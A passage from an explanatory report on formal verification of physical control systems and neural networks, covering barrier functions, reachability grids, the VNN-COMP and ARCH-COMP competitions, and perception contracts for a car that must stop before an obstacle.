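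Under full braking a = −b, so h′ = −v + v = 0. A car on the edge of the region can therefore hold h at zero until it stops, just touching the obstacle. Any gentler braking makes h′ negative, and the car leaves the region. The proof holds for all future time, although it only requires checking single instants. It depends on the two equations of motion, the braking limit b, the true values of d and v, and a controller that brakes fully when h reaches zero.

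A controller that follows only this rule could race up to the edge and then slam on the brakes. Ames and colleagues describe a gentler condition, h′ ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. With α(h) = k × h, the condition becomes a ceiling on the acceleration:

a ≤ b × (k × h/v − 1).

With k = 1 per second and a speed of 15 m/s, the ceiling looks like this.

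| Distance to obstacle (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 33.75 | 15 | 0 |
| 30 | 11.25 | −1.5 |
| 22.5 | 3.75 | −4.5 |
| 18.75 | 0 | −6 |

Engineers can use such a ceiling to correct the commands of any other controller, including a learned one.

Ames and colleagues also prove that if a system meets this condition outside the safe region too, it will return after noise pushes it out, because a negative h then has to rise. This doesn't help the stopping car, whose h′ can be zero at best. Once its h is negative it stays negative, so any allowance for error has to be made beforehand.

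When the disturbances are random, as with gusts of wind, certainty may be out of reach, but a similar argument limits the probability of failure. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, give the formula. Take a function B that is never negative and is large in unsafe states. Suppose it starts no higher than η, is at least γ in every unsafe state, and rises on average by no more than c per step. Then the chance of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most

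(η + c × T)/γ.

With γ = 1, η = 0.0001 and c = 0.000001, the bound for a system that takes ten steps a second is 0.07 percent over one minute and 3.6 percent over an hour. The guarantee weakens the longer the system runs, unless c is zero.

The barrier function for the car came from school physics, but there is no general method for deriving one for other machines. Ravanbakhsh automates the search. One program proposes a function from a given family, and a second looks for a state where the function fails the conditions. Any such state rules out that function and others like it. If the search finds no barrier function, the machine may still be safe.

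### Reaction time

The calculation so far assumes that the controller can act at any instant, but a digital controller makes decisions at intervals. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a stopping car whose controller may wait up to ε seconds between decisions. The controller may always brake. It may accelerate at A only if

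2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

The right-hand side comes from the worst case, in which the car accelerates for the whole interval and must then stop from its new position and speed. With A = 3 m/s² and 0.1 seconds between decisions, a car at 15 m/s may accelerate only if it is at least 21.0 metres away. With 0.5 seconds between decisions, it must be at least 30.6 metres away.

The proof works by induction. At the start, h is non-negative. If h is non-negative before one round of deciding and moving, it is non-negative afterwards, whichever choice the controller made. Whenever h is non-negative, so is d, so the requirement holds after any number of rounds. Engineers can write the car's program and motion as one formula and check every step of such a proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical movement.

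### Letting a program find the controller

To synthesize a controller, engineers often replace the continuous world with a *finite abstraction*, a model with a limited number of states. For the stopping car, the model could have the controller act every half second and allow only the speeds 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 m/s, so that each half second of full braking lowers the speed by one step. Dividing the last 100 metres before the obstacle into one-metre cells then gives 600 combinations of cell and speed.

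For each combination and each command, the program lists the cells where the car might end up. Braking from 15 to 12 m/s takes 6.75 metres, so a car 21 to 22 metres from the obstacle could end up in the 14–15 metre cell or the 15–16 metre cell. The program treats this uncertainty as a game in which the controller picks the command and an opponent picks the landing cell. It deletes every combination beyond the obstacle. Then it deletes every combination from which every available command could lead to a deleted one, and repeats this step until it finds no more to delete. The controller can keep the car in the remaining combinations forever, and the program has also produced a table of permitted commands.

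At 15 m/s, the surviving cells begin 21 metres from the obstacle. Between 21 and 29 metres the table permits only full braking, and at 29 metres or more it also permits coasting.

The true limit is 18.75 metres, so the one-metre cells overestimate it by 2.25 metres. A real car at 20 metres could stop in time, but the program deleted its cell because of the rounding. Samari and colleagues call this kind of abstraction *sound*, meaning that any controller it produces is correct. If it produces none, a safe controller might still exist. Half-metre cells lower the limit to 20 metres. Quarter-metre cells give exactly 18.75, because all five braking distances happen to be multiples of a quarter of a metre.

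The same approach also handles more complex requirements written in temporal logic, such as visiting several places in a fixed order. The program adds a record of the robot's progress to each state, then solves the game on this larger model.

### The cost of more dimensions

The stopping car has only two state variables, but a grid with M points for each of n variables has Mⁿ points in total. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) works this out for M = 101. Two variables need 10,201 points, four need more than a hundred million, and six need more than a trillion. Storing one number per point for six variables takes several terabytes. A robot arm has at least two variables per joint, an angle and a speed. A six-joint arm therefore needs about 10²⁴ points, without including any variables for a person nearby. Synthesis on a finite abstraction has the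 same problem because the number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

In practice, grid-based reachability is limited to roughly five or six variables, according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026). *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) applied the method to a vehicle with six state variables. Even on a coarsened grid, the computation took over 115 hours, and the resulting controller crashed in simulation before finishing three laps because the values between grid points were too inaccurate. The theory's safety guarantee applies to the exact solution and doesn't carry over to a coarse approximation.

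Faster hardware helps a little. Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver for graphics processors that handles a standard three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds, fast enough to recompute the tube while a robot moves. A four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis but 220 milliseconds with 51, too slow for a control loop that runs 30 times a second. They write that the exponential scaling is "unchanged by this work".

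The limit doesn't apply equally to every method. A barrier function needs no grid, but someone still has to find and check it. Fulton and colleagues cite an analysis of systems with up to a billion dimensions, but it covers only affine systems, in which each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant. Some systems are difficult for reasons besides size. When a machine switches abruptly between laws of motion, as a walking robot does when its foot lands, no program can compute the exact reachable set for every such machine (*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) discusses this result).

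### Two successes

Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013), in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, examined a robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon holds the instrument, which is also attached to the robot. Before the operation, the surgeon defines flat boundaries that the tip must not cross. Within a distance D of a boundary, the controller turns the velocity p′ that the surgeon's push would produce into

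p₁′ = p′ − (1 − d/D)(p′ · n)n,

where d is the distance to the boundary and n is an arrow of length one that points to the safe side. The controller thus removes a growing share of the movement at right angles to the boundary, and all of it at the boundary itself. With several boundaries, it applies the corrections one after another.

The robot's developers had already tried the system on a cadaver. They had noticed an irregularity where boundaries meet at an acute angle, but didn't know whether it mattered in practice. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that the algorithm was unsafe in general. The formula shows that it can fail in a narrow wedge, where correcting for one boundary pushes the tip toward the other after the controller may already have corrected for that one.

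The team then designed a new algorithm and produced a machine-checked proof that the tip stays on the safe side of any number of boundaries, however the surgeon's hand moves. Few test programmes could have revealed the original fault so clearly, and none could have proved that the new algorithm is free of it. The problem was well suited to proof because the algorithm receives the tip's position as numbers, a short equation describes the motion, and each boundary is a single inequality. The proof does not cover whether the surgeon has put the boundary in the right place.

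Verification has also worked on much larger programs, though the property proved was more modest. ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* describes a tool that proves the absence of run-time errors, such as a number too large for the memory reserved for it. Such an error led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket. In November 2003, Astrée took 80 minutes to prove that the 132,000 lines of primary flight control software for the Airbus A340 contained no run-time errors. Analyzing the A380's code took 14 hours and produced no false alarms, according to IEEE CSS (2019), a professional society for control engineers.

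Like the reachable-set method above, Astrée computes a range that contains every value a variable could take, then checks that no value in the range causes an error. If the range includes values the variable can never take, Astrée can raise a false alarm. Souyris and Delmas, who work at Airbus, explain in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that the company needs to reduce these false alarms to zero. Even with no run-time errors, software can still steer an aircraft into the ground.

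### What the proofs depend on

The equations of motion have to be right, or wrong by no more than a known amount. Suppose the road is damp and the brakes deliver 5 m/s² when the proof assumed 6. A car that starts braking at 18.75 metres then hits the obstacle at

√(225 − 2 × 5 × 18.75) ≈ 6.1 m/s,

or 22 km/h. Sensors also have to measure the state. If the software places the obstacle two metres too far away, a car that brakes at the last permitted moment hits it at about 4.9 m/s, even with perfect brakes.

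Engineers can allow for errors like these if they know how large they can get. Say that the brakes always deliver at least 5 m/s², the measured distance is off by at most 2 metres and the measured speed by at most 0.5 m/s. Then the car has to start braking at a measured distance of

2 + 15.5²/(2 × 5) ≈ 26.0 metres.

The same proof holds if the car leaves a margin of about seven metres. But if the error has no known limit, no margin can guarantee safety.

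Someone also has to be able to write the requirement down, which was easy for the stopping car and the surgical boundaries but is much harder for "drive considerately past a school". The grid methods work only if the state has few variables.

Fulton and colleagues identify three assumptions that existing proofs make and autonomous systems break. The first is that a symbolic description of the world, with numbers such as d, exists from the start. A real car has no input called "position of the stop sign" and must work it out from camera images. The second is that the designer knows every action that the car's own controller and other road users might choose. The model may allow several possible actions in each state, but it can't leave any out. In the stopping example the obstacle stands still, but a pedestrian can step sideways. The third is that the equations of motion are accurate enough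 to predict what each action does to distances and speeds.

For cars, this last assumption is probably the least troublesome of the three, because engineers can measure brakes and tyres and set cautious limits. That is harder to do for soft tissue under a surgical instrument or an unfamiliar object in a gripper.

### Proofs from data

When a machine's equations of motion are unknown, researchers mainly work from recordings of how it behaves. Samari and colleagues review several hundred papers that take this approach. In the indirect version, researchers fit a model to the data and apply the classical tools to it. The proof is only as good as the fit, and for nonlinear systems it is hard to tell how far the fitted model is from the true dynamics. In the direct version, researchers skip the model and look for a barrier function or a finite abstraction that satisfies the required conditions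 on the data. They then need a reason to believe that the conditions also hold for states they never tried, and Samari and colleagues identify three.

Random sampling is one of them. Researchers start the system in many randomly chosen states and pick a barrier function that works for all of them. If the function has k adjustable coefficients (and the conditions on them are convex), then

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + k + 1)

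samples are enough to conclude, with confidence 1 − β, that the conditions fail for at most a share ε of states. For ten coefficients, a share of 1 percent and a one-in-a-million chance of a misleading sample, about 5,000 samples will do. A share of 0.1 percent takes about 50,000, and no finite number brings it to zero.

Like any statistical bound, this one needs independent and representative samples. It also limits the share of offending states, not the share of journeys that reach one. If the offending 1 percent lies just in front of obstacles, where the car has to brake hardest, many journeys may pass through it.

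Researchers can remove the exceptions if they know a limit on how quickly the system's behaviour can change from one state to the next, called a *Lipschitz constant* L. If every state lies within a distance ρ of some tested state, and the conditions hold at every tested state with a margin of at least L × ρ, then they hold everywhere. For a system without randomness, this result is as strong as a classical proof, but it again requires testing a grid of states. Halving ρ takes about four times as many tests with two variables and about 4,000 times as many with twelve. Researchers also need a trustworthy value of L for a system whose equations nobody knows. On a road with patches of ice, braking changes so abruptly that L may be very large.

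The proofs that need the least data rely on knowing the form of the equations but not the numbers in them. Suppose the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command, with unknown weights. With n state variables and m commands, a single noise-free recording of at least n + m time steps (three for the stopping car) can determine all the weights if it is varied enough. If the driver never touches the pedals during the recording, the data contain nothing about braking, however long the recording is. The guarantee also fails if the form is wrong, as it is on a slippery road, where pressing the brake twice as hard doesn't double the deceleration.

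Random sampling and Lipschitz methods both require researchers to restart the system in thousands of chosen states, which Samari and colleagues consider practical mainly in simulators. A guarantee obtained in a simulator applies only to the simulator. The single-recording method, as Samari and colleagues describe it, needs direct measurements of every state variable. A car that finds the obstacle by camera doesn't have those measurements.

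## How large a neural network can be verified?

The equations of a trained neural network are known exactly, unlike those of soft tissue or an icy road. Running the network takes only multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, so a program can try to prove statements about it, such as "for every input in this range, the steering command stays below this limit". How large the network can be depends mostly on the statement. In the main public competition of 2026, programs proved statements about a network with 138 million parameters, but only about changes to the pixels of single photographs. When the proof has to cover several seconds of a machine's motion under a network's control, the largest examples have at most about a thousand neurons.

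### A proof by hand

Most of the networks in this research consist of *ReLU* neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A network with one input x and two such neurons is small enough to verify by hand:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x).

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1. The claim is true because the network computes the absolute value of x, but a verifier has to prove it from the weights alone.

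The simplest method is *interval bound propagation*, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If x is between −1 and 1, then so is −x, and each neuron's output is between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. They cannot both output 1, since the first does so only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

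*Branch and bound* splits the range and bounds each part separately. For x from 0 to 1, the first neuron's output is between 0 and 1 and the second's is exactly 0, so y ≤ 1. For x from −1 to 0, the first neuron's output is exactly 0 and the second's is between 0 and 1, so again y ≤ 1. These two cases cover every x in the range, which completes the proof.

More advanced verifiers track straight-line bounds through the network instead of plain ranges. When x is between −1 and 1, relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and relu(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and shows that y = relu(x) + relu(−x) is at most 1, without splitting the problem into cases.

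Lines can also be too loose. Take

y = relu(x) − relu(2x − 1),

again with x from −1 to 1. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5, but intervals only give y ≤ 1. For a bound from lines, we need one line above the first neuron and one below the second. Any line α(2x − 1) with α between 0 and 1 stays below the second neuron. The best choice is α = 1/4, which gives y ≤ 0.75. If we split at x = 0, both neurons are off in the left half, so y = 0 there. In the right half the first neuron's output is simply x, and choosing α = 1/2 gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

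The strongest current verifiers combine these steps. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning program, α,β-CROWN, which passes lines through the layers on a graphics processor, adjusts the slopes to tighten the bounds, and splits cases when the bounds are still too loose. It stops when it has proved every case, found an input that breaks the claim, or run out of time.

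### Why the cases multiply

Each split fixes one neuron as on or off. Once a program has fixed every neuron, the network is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and standard methods can find its maximum quickly. But each neuron that isn't yet fixed can double the number of cases, so 300 of them give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The actual number is usually far smaller. If the range of inputs is narrow, most neurons stay either on or off across the whole range and need no split. Many combinations are also impossible, as in the first example, where the two neurons are never on together.

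Even a small network can have an enormous number of cases to check. Suppose one layer computes 2(relu(x) + relu(−x)) − 1. As x goes from −1 to 1, its graph is a V that falls from 1 to −1 and rises back to 1. Feeding the result into a second copy of the layer produces a W with four straight pieces, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Twenty copies have only 40 neurons, but the graph has 2²⁰ pieces, more than a million, and an error could be confined to one of them.

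Deciding whether any input in a given range makes a neural network produce an output in a given range of bad outputs is *NP-complete*. This means that a "yes" answer is easy to confirm, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) gives the argument that a "yes" is easy to confirm. If someone supplies the right on-or-off setting for every neuron, only a linear program remains, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

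The second part relies on encoding a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, as a neural network. The task in 3-SAT is to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that a long formula comes out true. One can build a ReLU network that takes the variables as inputs and outputs 1 when the formula is true. A second output rises above zero if any input is not 0 or 1. Anyone who could always verify such networks quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) points out that earlier proofs were flawed, because an input such as 0.5 could satisfy the network without matching any true-or-false choice, but the result still holds. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), it holds even for networks only four neurons wide, because a narrow network can still have many layers.

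If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, then no program can settle every verification question in polynomial time. The time might still not have to grow exponentially. Researchers used to argue that it does by citing the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time, but AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time eventually grows more slowly than any exponential, with a computer-checked proof.

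This won't speed up verifiers. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the similar algorithm from OpenAI does better than trying every combination only for formulas with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. NP-completeness also concerns the hardest networks anyone could construct, and the ones that engineers train may be much easier to verify. People have to run the verifiers to find out how much easier.

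### The 2026 competition

Researchers have held VNN-COMP, a competition for programs that verify neural networks, every year since 2020. Each task, or *instance*, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the programs on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Seven programs completed the evaluation in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). There were thirteen in 2026, and α,β-CROWN won in both years.

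The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and then tried line bounds without any splitting, settled 1,551 but produced only 544 proofs, so most of the winner's proofs needed more than line bounds alone.

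The 94 percent depends heavily on which benchmarks the competing teams voted to include. Almost a third of the instances concern small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled every one. Without those instances, its share falls to 91 percent. Its results on some of the benchmarks show that the number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of whether α,β-CROWN can settle an instance.

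| Benchmark | Parameters | Input numbers | Instances | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,300 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
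| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance networks show how much the programs have improved. Each has 300 neurons, takes five numbers that describe two aircraft, and recommends a turn. When researchers first verified them, some instances took days and others never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 instances with a limit of about two minutes per instance.

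VGG-16, an image classifier, is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which range from allowing a change to only one pixel to allowing changes to all of them. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller but were harder to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind language models and vision-language-action models, multiply values that all depend on the input, which makes tight bounds hard to find. To make verification feasible, the benchmark's designers had cut the networks down to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. They had also removed the images that a basic method could verify and most of those with known counterexamples, so the 123 proofs out of 200 don't measure how often a verifier would succeed on a random image.

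Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while no other program reported more than 123. This may be a real advance, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark also has so few known counterexamples left that the organisers would seldom catch a program that wrongly reported "proved".

### What the proofs cover

Most of the image properties are about *local robustness*. The verifier takes one photograph and proves that the network's answer stays the same if every pixel value changes by no more than a small amount ε. For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, or one step of brightness on the usual scale. This range covers a huge number of images, but to a person they all look identical to the original. If the object moves slightly to the left, the new image usually falls outside the range, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

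One benchmark comes closer to what a robot needs. Its networks recognise objects in a room, and the property to be verified allows for a small movement of the camera. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 instances and proved the property in 93 of them. But the designers' examples of such movements are a turn of 0.00025 degrees and a shift of 0.01 millimetres, which is much less than a working arm vibrates.

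Three traffic-sign networks lacked even local robustness in most tests. The tests checked whether each network would classify three images the same way after pixel changes of five different sizes. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 instances, and no program proved robustness in any instance. Two of the networks classified more than 95 percent of German signs correctly, so high average accuracy did not indicate robustness. All three use weights of only +1 and −1 to save memory, so other sign classifiers might do better.

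Engineers would like to prove that a car's network detects every pedestrian, but nobody can yet express that as a condition on pixels. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks don't have this problem because their inputs are already physical quantities, so a property can cover a whole region of situations a pilot might meet.

### Networks in a closed loop

In a closed loop, a verifier has to combine the network with the machine's equations of motion. It starts with a range of states and computes the range of commands the network could give. From both ranges, it computes the range of states a fraction of a second later, then repeats the process. Each round overestimates slightly, and the next round starts from the enlarged range, so the computed range can grow until it includes unsafe states that the real machine would never reach.

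Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compare four programs on 12 such problems in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. One is a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons, whose five inputs include the car's speed and the distance to the car ahead. The car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The car ahead starts 79 to 100 metres in front, travelling at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and suddenly brakes at about 2 m/s². The controller must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance its own car covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at the start.

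CORA, a program from the Technical University of Munich, proved in 3.2 seconds that the gap stays large enough for five seconds, during which the network gives 50 commands. The other three programs were faster. According to the benchmark's equations, the car ahead is still going about 23 m/s after five seconds, so the proof ends well before it could stop. The proof also assumes that the controller knows the distance and speeds exactly.

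A spacecraft-docking problem has remained unsolved for at least two years, although its controller has only two layers of 256 neurons. The craft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. It appears safe in simulations, but CORA's estimate of the states it could reach grew uncontrollably, and the program gave no verdict after 95 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the curved shape of the speed limit. The starting conditions probably make it worse, because at the nearest starting point the limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest permitted start is 0.396 m/s, so even a 2 percent overestimate exceeds the limit. JuliaReach, another verification program, found a proof after its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

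Frequent commands also make a controller harder to verify. One controller balances a pole on a cart by giving 50 commands a second for ten seconds. CORA's developers had to shrink the range of each of the four starting values to 40 percent of its original width before CORA could prove that the pole settles. The smaller set contains about 2.6 percent (0.4⁴) of the original one.

In another problem, a small robot has to get around an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. Two controllers can do this, each with two layers of 64 neurons. The developers trained the first in the standard way and the second to tolerate uncertainty about the robot's position. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could not verify the first. So the way engineers train a network can matter more than its size.

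### Compared with the networks in cars and robots

We estimate the parameter counts of the closed-loop controllers from their layers. The cruise controller has about 1,800 parameters and the docking controller about 68,000. KE:SAI's camera-only driving network has 68 million, a thousand times as many as the docking controller. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, a vision-language-action model for driving, has 34 billion, about 19 million times as many as the cruise controller.

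VGG-16 has twice as many parameters as KE:SAI's network, so size alone doesn't make a driving network impossible to verify. A verifier might well prove that tiny pixel changes to one recorded street scene leave the chosen path nearly unchanged. Proving something about driving is much harder, because the proof would have to cover dozens of consecutive runs of the network and account for how the camera image changes as the car moves.

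For the largest models, even local proofs are mostly infeasible. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to show that GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, keeps predicting the same next word when the numbers that encode its input change slightly. The method estimates how far the output can move and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 percent of the examples at one size of change, but some of the certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, it certified 40 percent, with no observed errors. Because the experimenters picked the factor that made the errors disappear, these certificates are good evidence but not proofs. Alpamayo 2 Super is more than 270 times as large as GPT-2.

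The gap between the networks that can be verified and those used in real systems is unlikely to close by itself. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) observes that the complexity that made learned robot controllers useful also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them. If verifiers improve tenfold while the models grow a hundredfold, the share of real systems that anyone can verify will shrink.

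### Learned barrier functions

With a barrier function, engineers don't have to follow the machine through time, and they can train a small network to serve as one. For the car that has to stop before an obstacle, with full braking of 6 m/s², the exact barrier function was d − v²/12. Now replace the curve v²/12 with three ReLU neurons:

g(v) = (5/6) × (relu(v) + relu(v − 5) + relu(v − 10)),

and let h = d − g(v). Under full braking, h changes at the rate −v + 6 × g′(v), where g′(v) is the slope of g. For h never to fall, the slope must be at least v/6.

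Checking this takes only three cases, because the slope is constant between the points where neurons switch on.

| Speed (m/s) | Slope of g | Slope needed at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 5–10 | 10/6 | 10/6 |
| 10–15 | 15/6 | 15/6 |

The condition holds at every speed up to 15 m/s, so the car can always stop if h is non-negative. However, g requires more distance than the car needs. At 15 m/s, it requires 25 metres when 18.75 would be enough. Using 15 evenly spaced neurons reduces the requirement to 20 metres, but means checking 15 cases.

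Training would not usually produce exactly these slopes. If the last slope were 2.4 instead of 2.5, the condition would fail above 14.4 m/s. A verifier would report a speed such as 15 m/s as a counterexample, and the developers could add it to the training data and retrain the network.

VNN-COMP includes two benchmarks of this kind. For one, the designers trained barrier-like safety functions for control tasks with two to six state variables, and combined each function with the controller and the laws of motion in a single network of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The property must hold for every state in the permitted range, so it is much stronger than robustness around one example. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. Grid methods can also handle this many state variables, but a few thousand parameters take far less memory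 than a grid of a trillion points.

The other benchmark concerns a drone that moves in two dimensions. The benchmark's designers trained a controller together with a Lyapunov function, whose value must keep falling as the drone settles. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck resolved all 80 instances, 68 of them with proofs, and no other program proved any. To keep the problem simple enough, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with another small network trained to approximate them. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and someone would still have to bound how far it differs from the drone.

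With a learned barrier function h, engineers must still show that the controller's commands keep h from falling, or install a backup that brakes when h gets low.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can make a network easier to verify by using the verifier's bounds during training. In ordinary training, a program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on individual examples. In *certified training*, the program also passes a range of inputs around each example through the network, as in the hand calculation, and penalises the network if the resulting bounds allow a wrong answer. Networks trained this way tend to have fewer neurons that switch between on and off within the range, so the verifier has fewer cases to check.

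Making a network easier to verify reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. The "certified" column gives the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and that α,β-CROWN can prove robust.

| Network | Permitted change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
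| Wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Wider | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% |

Requiring robustness against changes four times as large lowered the standard network's accuracy by 26 percentage points. With the smaller changes, the wider network was slightly more accurate, but the verifier could certify fewer of its answers and ran out of time more than twice as often, even with 1,000 seconds per image. Proving that a network's answers are consistent does not make a car safer if the network misreads two in five camera images.

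The navigation robot is a more encouraging case because its robustly trained controller does the same job and can be verified in less than a hundredth of the time. Control networks have a few physical inputs and a clear task, and training them against uncertainty also prepares them for real sensor errors. For perception, the loss of accuracy is a strong argument against relying on robust training for now.

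### The proved network and the deployed one

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. If a program then subtracts 16,777,216, it gets 0, but if it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets the correct answer, 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

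These differences are usually tiny, but they matter when a proof has no margin. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. One program could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both answers would count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet its limits exactly. If the output missed the target by up to 0.0001, the program still got its points, but the result could not overturn another program's proof.

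Engineers can allow for rounding errors by adding a margin. If the output y must not exceed 1 and they can show that rounding never changes it by more than 0.01, then proving y ≤ 0.99 for exact numbers ensures that the rounded output stays within the limit. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, can include the rounding in their own calculations when they run on an ordinary processor.

To fit a network into a vehicle, developers often compress it by *quantising* it, which means storing each weight with only a few bits. This produces a new network, and a proof about the original doesn't carry over unless someone bounds how much their outputs differ. Verifying the quantised network directly can be harder still. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), the problem is PSPACE-hard when the property refers to individual bits. This means it is at least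 as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP.

Whether a proof applies can also depend on how often the network updates its command. In one problem that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a pendulum starts 57 to 67 degrees from upright, and a network has half a second to bring it within 57 degrees. Three programs proved that the network succeeds when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the network as updating continuously, and in that model the network fails.

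Verifiers can also contain errors. VNN-COMP has a benchmark with hidden counterexamples to catch programs that wrongly report a proof, and even α,β-CROWN incurred one penalty there. On other benchmarks, the organisers accept a reported proof unless another program finds a valid counterexample. They eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a much simpler program can check, as already happens in mathematics. Until then, engineers who rely on a verifier's proof also rely on many thousands of lines of unverified code.

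## Can a proof cover what a camera and a perception network report?

Even a verifier that could handle a network of any size would need a requirement to prove, and nobody can write "detects every pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. A proof would also have to account for the camera, which produces different images of the same street at noon, at dusk and in the rain. Researchers have found several ways around these two problems, all of which prove something about part of the system and rely on an assumption about images for the rest.

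### The missing specification

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2020; first version 2016) illustrate the problem with the example of a car that brakes automatically for obstacles. To prove that the car's network classifies objects correctly, engineers would need a formal definition of every kind of road user, which may be impossible to write. Defining a pedestrian as "an upright shape with two legs", for example, leaves out a person in a wheelchair and includes a shop mannequin. More clauses would help, but each would have to end in a rule about colour values. The definition would have to divide all possible images into those that show a pedestrian and those that don't, and for a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels there are 256¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, a number with more than four million digits.

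Developers use labelled examples instead. People mark the pedestrians in a large set of images, and training adjusts the network until its output mostly matches their labels. The labels define the right answer only for those images, but a proof needs a right answer for every image the camera might record.

The second gap is in modelling the scene, the light and the camera. To prove something about the closed loop, an engineer has to state which images could reach the network when, for example, a pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead. Those images depend on clothing, the sun, dirt on the lens and things that nobody thought to list. If the engineer allows any image, the network could output anything, and the verifier would find crashes that could never happen. If the model is too narrow, the proof succeeds but doesn't cover some images that real cameras record.

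Seshia and colleagues suggest writing the specification for the whole car instead of for the network. A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from every object" can be expressed in metres rather than pixels. Engineers can then work backward from that requirement to the accuracy that the network must have.

### A contract for the stopping car

Suppose the stopping car, which can brake at 6 m/s², now gets its distance to the obstacle from a camera and a network, under a perception contract that the estimate is always within 10 percent of the truth. A reading of 30 metres then means that the obstacle is between 30/1.1 = 27.3 and 30/0.9 = 33.3 metres away. The highest speed from which the car can stop in a distance d is √(2 × 6 × d). That gives

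√(12 × 30) = 19.0 m/s

if the reading is exact, but only

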